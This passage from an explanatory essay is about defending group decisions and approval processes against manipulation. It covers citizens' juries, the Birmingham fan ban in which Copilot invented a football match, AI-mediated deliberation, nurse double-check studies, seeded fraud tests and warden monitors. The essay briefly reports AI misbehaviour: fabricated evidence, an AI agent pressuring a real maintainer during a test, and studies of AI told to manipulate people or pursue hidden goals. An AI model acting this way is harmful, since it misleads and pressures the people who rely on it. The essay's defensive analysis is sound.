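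A facilitator can give one side the last word before each break, or move on when a juror raises an awkward fact. The person who writes the summary can choose among several accurate statements. Of the 12 jurors, seven put closing the road first, three preferred to leave it alone and two wanted to stabilize its steep slopes. "Most jurors favored closure," "five of the 12 wanted to keep the road" and "nobody's first choice was to seal it" are all true, and a newspaper would write a different headline for each.

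Organizers can divide these jobs among different people, for the same reason that a company has different people handle payments and supplier records. Rival campaigns can agree on the question and each nominate witnesses, and the jurors can call others. The jurors should approve the final text line by line, and those who disagree should write their own statement.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell when organizers have gone wrong, because the people who complain usually have a stake in the result. In 2016, a citizens' jury in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste, and about two-thirds of the jurors rejected the plan. *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) relays complaints from jurors that the process favored the plan. A reply there points out that the complaints came through an anti-nuclear campaigner.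 Publishing recordings and the full witness list would let people judge such complaints without having to trust either side.

### The Birmingham football ban

The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans mentioned in the last section was for a match against Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group, which advises on crowd safety, made the decision. Two official inquiries allow a fairly exact account of it. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives preliminary findings by Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is a report by members of parliament.

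- **7 October:** Police briefed the group orally. Cooke found what the lead officer said broadly accurate.
- **9 October:** The group's chair asked police for a clearer rationale for excluding the fans, because there had been some challenge to the idea.
- **10 October:** A police commander replied with a letter that contained inaccurate claims about disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Some of its questionable material came from an AI search.
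- **16 October:** Police gave another oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors, and the group decided on the ban.
- **24 October:** After public criticism, the group met to consider the matter afresh. Police supplied a written report with more errors, including a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The ban remained.

The invented match therefore can't have caused the original decision, but it was in the evidence when the group reconsidered. A police interviewee told Cooke's team that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

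Other errors in the written report probably mattered more. It said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told inspectors that the person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi fan, and that the attackers were apparently pro-Palestinian. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch commanders said 1,200. It described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police assessment.

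#### What the group checked

The group did ask the police, who had made the claims, for more justification, once before the decision and once after it. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group had not challenged the evidence enough, although events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. It also concluded that the group had given police the chance to harden their case, to the point of making false claims. When a group demands written reasons after it has decided, the people who must supply them have a motive to exaggerate.

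*The Sunday Times* later asked the Dutch police about details in the written report, and they did not recognize some of them. A member of the safety group could have done the same in October, and could have checked in a few minutes whether West Ham had ever played Maccabi.

The police had also bypassed some of their own checks. The officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the written report, and some of its material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit. Police asked their Dutch counterparts about Maccabi's fans but apparently not forces in other countries where the team had played more recently. They heard from many people who opposed the match but did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after recommending the ban. Cooke noted that an unusually large and senior group of officers attended the safety group's meetings. He concluded that the strength of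 their case left other members little or no option but to accept it.

#### Error and manipulation

The AI's contribution was an error, and neither inquiry found that anyone had used AI to deceive the group. Cooke also saw no sign of malign intent by individual officers. The Home Affairs Committee could not conclude that political pressure had caused the ban, but it could not rule out political influence. The group included councillors who had campaigned against the match. One of them failed to declare this interest at the first meeting and withdrew only from the meeting on 24 October, after the group had made its decision.

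A persuader could still manipulate such a group by misleading the one person who does the police research, because senior officers would then repeat the persuader's claims.

#### What the professional duties achieved

Police standards required accurate evidence and proper records, but the officer who met the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Investigators could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. The chief constable told parliament twice that the invented match had not come from AI, then corrected this in writing. The Home Affairs Committee found that he had not known AI was the source, because staff had used Copilot without authorization and had not initially told him.

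In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The duties have made the alleged failures visible and possibly punishable, but nine months after the match, which was too late to affect this decision. They may make other officers more careful.

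Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the inspectorate's full report, published that September. The report recommends new guidance under which members of safety groups would declare any use of AI and have a person verify anything it produced. The declaration is the weaker safeguard, because someone who uses AI without permission is unlikely to declare it. Verification doesn't depend on disclosure if a member from a different organization checks the most important facts in every report, whether a person or AI wrote it.

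### AI inside the discussion

Researchers have also tried using AI to improve deliberation. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. The system collected opinions from members of small groups in Britain and drafted statements that everyone in a group might support. Members ranked the drafts and criticized the top-ranked one, and the system revised it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

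These experiments showed that an AI could write an acceptable group statement when its designers wanted one. The drafting role would also be useful to a persuader, because people who are pleased to have reached agreement may not notice what the statement leaves out. Ranking the drafts protects members only partly, since the AI chooses which drafts to offer. Members should be able to write their own draft and include it in the same vote.

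#### Preparing people to talk

Li and colleagues used AI before the discussion instead of during it. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes either talking to an AI that asked about their reasoning, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. The researchers told the AI to stay neutral and to help people separate what they knew from what they were assuming.

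Groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video groups and 0.27 compared with the writing groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. The AI made no detectable difference in groups where everyone started on the same side, so it is not a solution for a group that a persuader has already brought into agreement.

The language model that scored each message for qualities such as justification and respect had also prepared the participants, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers found that its scores agreed well with another model's and with human ratings of 108 messages, which makes a large bias less likely.

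Total opinion change was about the same in all three conditions, and its direction did not differ, so this AI does not appear to have steered people. But it did affect when they changed their opinions. During the seven minutes, 30% of participants who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. A persuader with the same seven minutes could talk to each member alone before anyone else could object. A deliberative body that uses such a tool should publish the tool's instructions and let an outside group test it for bias.

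de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, suggest a different order. People would first develop their own ideas without AI, then use it to express them clearly, and finally have it raise objections that the group might make. They argue that starting with AI would push members toward similar ways of framing the question, which would leave the group with less to disagree about. They offer no experiment, but the first step costs little and fits the earlier advice to record a judgment before reading an AI's.

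#### Simulated agreement

A government short of time might ask AI agents to simulate a citizens' assembly instead of convening one. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested how well such simulations match real groups. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason card puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's initial answer.

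Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with a model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

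Seeing each other's messages strongly influenced the agents in chat mode. When Shao hid the messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, perhaps because copies of the same model tend to reach the same answer anyway. The experiment used one logic puzzle and mainly one model, so the exact gap may not apply to public policy. It also tested simulated discussions, and a model that summarizes a real discussion might not exaggerate agreement similarly. But a simulated assembly could leave out a minority view that a real one would have included.

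In Shao's human groups, about a fifth of the people never posted a message. The share of groups in full agreement ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao counted these people and others who had not submitted a final answer. A person or an AI writing a summary can produce a consensus by treating silence as assent. A deliberative body should therefore ask every member to vote privately on the final text, then publish how many supported it, opposed it or did not answer.

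## Testing whether the checks work

An organization can adopt every rule described so far without knowing whether its staff follow them well enough to stop manipulation. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, many of which have for decades required two nurses to check certain medicines. Researchers have observed these checks on the wards.

### What nurses do when two must check

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5% of these cases, the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be. The second nurse checked independently only 36 times, or 1.0%. In the other 6.5%, the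 nurses left the check incomplete or skipped it.

Where the hospital required a second check, doses that got one were about as likely to involve an error as doses that did not. (The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.) Anyone auditing the paperwork would probably still have concluded that the rule was working. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

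Second checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital left the decision to them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. Perhaps nurses who ask for a check have a particular doubt that a colleague can settle, though they may also be more careful in general. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarizes an experiment that avoids this problem through randomization. Double-checking caught more errors than single-checking in a simulated case.

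*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses carried out from about half to almost all of the required double-checks, depending on the setting. Many studies count a check as done if someone recorded it, but a record doesn't show whether the check was independent.

A company can cheaply copy the observers' method by having someone from another department sit with approvers for a few days and note what each one looked at before deciding, where it came from and who had already given an opinion. People probably check more carefully when watched, so their usual checks are likely to be worse than what the observer sees.

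### Sending false requests through the real process

Real frauds are rare, so observers will seldom see whether staff would catch one. In a seeded test, authorized testers send false requests through the real process and record what happens. They might email the manufacturer's payments clerk new bank details for a supplier, then phone the clerk using a cloned voice. A failure is counted only if the payment would have gone out, whereas the phishing trials described earlier counted clicks.

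Hospitals have planted errors in simulations to see whether staff catch them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 55% of staff noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the record. Staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Such tests can also show how to improve a check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which nurses doing a second check caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

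Because a seeded test gives someone permission to try to defraud the company, at least two senior people outside the tested team should agree in writing on its dates, methods and limits. The payment software should block the test payment at the last step. The testers should get the supplier's consent to use its name. If an AI plays the persuader, the testers should keep it off the open internet. The AISI incident, in which an AI agent pressured a real software maintainer, began as an authorized test.

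Staff should know that tests will happen during the year, but not when. If they suspect a test, they should still treat the request as real. Otherwise a fraudster could get past the checks by hinting that the request is a drill.

Testers should avoid cruel pretexts such as layoffs or a sick child, tell the people involved about the test soon afterward, and report results for the process without naming employees. Researchers who deceive volunteers already accept similar duties. An ethics committee supervised the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which had 10,101 participants. Afterward, participants saw a video and a written explanation, then took a quiz to check that they understood. Employees can't withdraw as easily as paid volunteers, so their employer owes them at least as much care.

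Testers should include some genuine but unusual requests, because a process that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of false ones. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested a second AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the user about manipulation. Among 120 people making decisions such as whom to hire, this "warden" cut a manipulative AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. But it also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest AI.

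A check that passes a test on payments may still fail on hiring decisions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the AI was most effective on investment choices and least effective on health choices, and results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Testers should also count bad approvals rather than manipulative phrases. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only a hidden goal. This difference had no significant effect on what participants believed or did.

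### What a clean record proves

If a process stops all 60 false requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 5%. A process that fails 5% of the time would stop 60 in a row with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 5% is roughly the highest rate that remains plausible. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean tests, more than most organizations could run without staff noticing a pattern.

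At a 5% failure rate, a persuader that made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time.

The rule of three also assumes that real attacks resemble the tests, but a persuader that adapts will look for the kind of request that the process handles worst. For example, the 60 tests might cover ten kinds of request, with six tests of each. If the process always stops nine kinds but approves 30% of the tenth, say refunds to former customers, it would still pass all 60 tests 12% of the time (0.7^6). Its average failure rate across the ten kinds would be only 3%, but a persuader that found the weakness would succeed on 30% of its attempts.

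Testers can adapt too, by changing the story after each refusal and concentrating on requests that nearly got through. This makes them more likely to find a weakness, but the rule of three no longer applies because the tests are not a random sample.

### Estimating independence from the records

An organization's ordinary records can help show whether two reviewers judge independently. If each refuses 10% of requests and they decide independently, both should refuse the same request 1% of the time. Suppose the records show that this happened 8% of the time. Because the reviewers have equal refusal rates, the correlation between their decisions is the excess over 1% divided by the largest possible excess: (0.08 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01), or about 0.78.

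When two reviewers refuse mostly the same requests, the overlap may be harmless, even though it looks alarming. Suppose about 8% of requests have real faults. Two careful reviewers who have never spoken will both refuse those, and each may also wrongly refuse about 2% of the sound ones. Their records would look the same as those of two reviewers who usually follow the same AI assistant.

Seeded cases help separate these explanations, because the testers know the right answers. If they send 100 false requests and each of the two reviewers approves 20, independent reviewers would both approve about four of the same requests. If both approve 12, the correlation between their mistakes is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.04), or 0.5. Legitimate agreement can't explain this overlap, because reviewers who saw the real faults would have refused the requests. The earlier formula for how often a persuader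 fools both approvers should therefore use 0.5 for r, not the 0.78 from the refusal records.

The overlap might arise because some of the false requests were more convincing than others. To test whether a shared assistant is responsible, the testers could repeat the exercise but have one reviewer work without it. If the overlap shrinks by more than chance would explain, the assistant was probably a common cause. A test of 20 requests would be too small to tell, because independent reviewers would both approve about one and the correlated pair two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

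### Signs of capture

A captured group's minutes and signatures will look normal. Some patterns in its records can reveal a problem, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals disappear | Requesters have learned the rules and send better requests | Whether the group refuses seeded bad requests |
| Approvals arrive within seconds | The approver read the file before opening the form | Which documents the approver opened, and when |
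| Members who objected leave the group | Their terms ended or they changed jobs | Who decided on each departure, and what the former members say |
| Several members give reasons in identical wording | They used a standard template | Whether the wording comes from the template or from the requester |

Someone outside the group should do the checking, because members who have been won over will sincerely offer the innocent explanation. That person should also allow for chance, since a reviewer who normally refuses 10% of requests will still approve 30 in a row about 4% of the time. With 20 such reviewers, there is a 58% chance that at least one will approve all of their next 30 requests.

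Slow approvals are not necessarily independent. Westbrook and colleagues found that double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, yet nearly all the required ones were primed. Rank may also explain a lack of refusals, since Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A persuader could exploit this existing hesitation by persuading the senior person.

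### Persuaders too strong to test against

An organization cannot safely test its checks against an AI more persuasive than any now available. If such an AI existed, using it on employees would create the danger that the checks are meant to prevent.

Some writers on AI safety have proposed using weaker AI models as stand-ins for people. Developers would train a strong model to steer a weak one toward chosen decisions, then see which protections stop it. The gap in ability between the models would imitate the gap between a superhuman persuader and people, and no person would be at risk. Such tests would also be cheap. Wachowiak and colleagues ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations for about $1,000 in fees.

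Models don't respond to persuasion as people do. When Wachowiak and colleagues tested models on the same four scenarios as their human participants, the models were harder to manipulate and usually followed the warden's warnings much more closely. A company that relied on the simulation would therefore have overestimated how much the warnings would help people. No single model predicted human decisions well, though the average of several came closer. The researchers recommend using the simulation to compare designs, not to estimate how easily people give in.

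Testing an AI on a bot instead of people can also make a strong persuader look weak. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade a bot that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 had to work out for itself what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, but its lead was clearly significant only when the persuaders could see information about what the target knew and wanted.

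Other stand-ins give in too easily. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five advanced AI models with a crude persuader that merely repeated that a claim was true or false. Against two stand-ins built from ordinary language models, the crude persuader ranked first of the six in one case and second in the other. It came last against a stand-in that the researchers built to track its beliefs and update them by explicit rules. An AI judge rated this stand-in's behavior about as humanlike as that of real participants, but the stand-in was barely better than the ordinary models at reproducing how particular people's beliefs changed.

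Using many models would remove only the errors they don't share. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models to judge whether replies on a Reddit forum had changed the original poster's mind. The models' agreement with the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed considerably more with each other. Training a persuader against such a model could make matters worse, because the persuader may learn odd inputs that persuade the model but would never persuade a person.

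Stand-ins are still useful for finding faults in a procedure, such as software that lets a requester resubmit a refused payment to someone else. A protection that fails in tests with stand-ins is worth examining more closely, but passing those tests doesn't show that it will work with people.

A better way to prepare for a much stronger persuader is to assume that it has already persuaded someone. The organization asks one approver to cooperate fully with the testers and sees how much damage they can do together. The testers then repeat the test with two people cooperating, and again with the chief executive. Security teams do something similar when they assume at the start of an exercise that an attacker has an employee's password.

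This shows how many people a persuader would have to win over, and which ones, but not how hard each would be to persuade. If one person's cooperation is enough to release the $2 million, the company has no collective check, even if its policy requires one. The testers should also plant a false statement in the AI assistant's summary of a request and count everyone who relies on that summary as persuaded.
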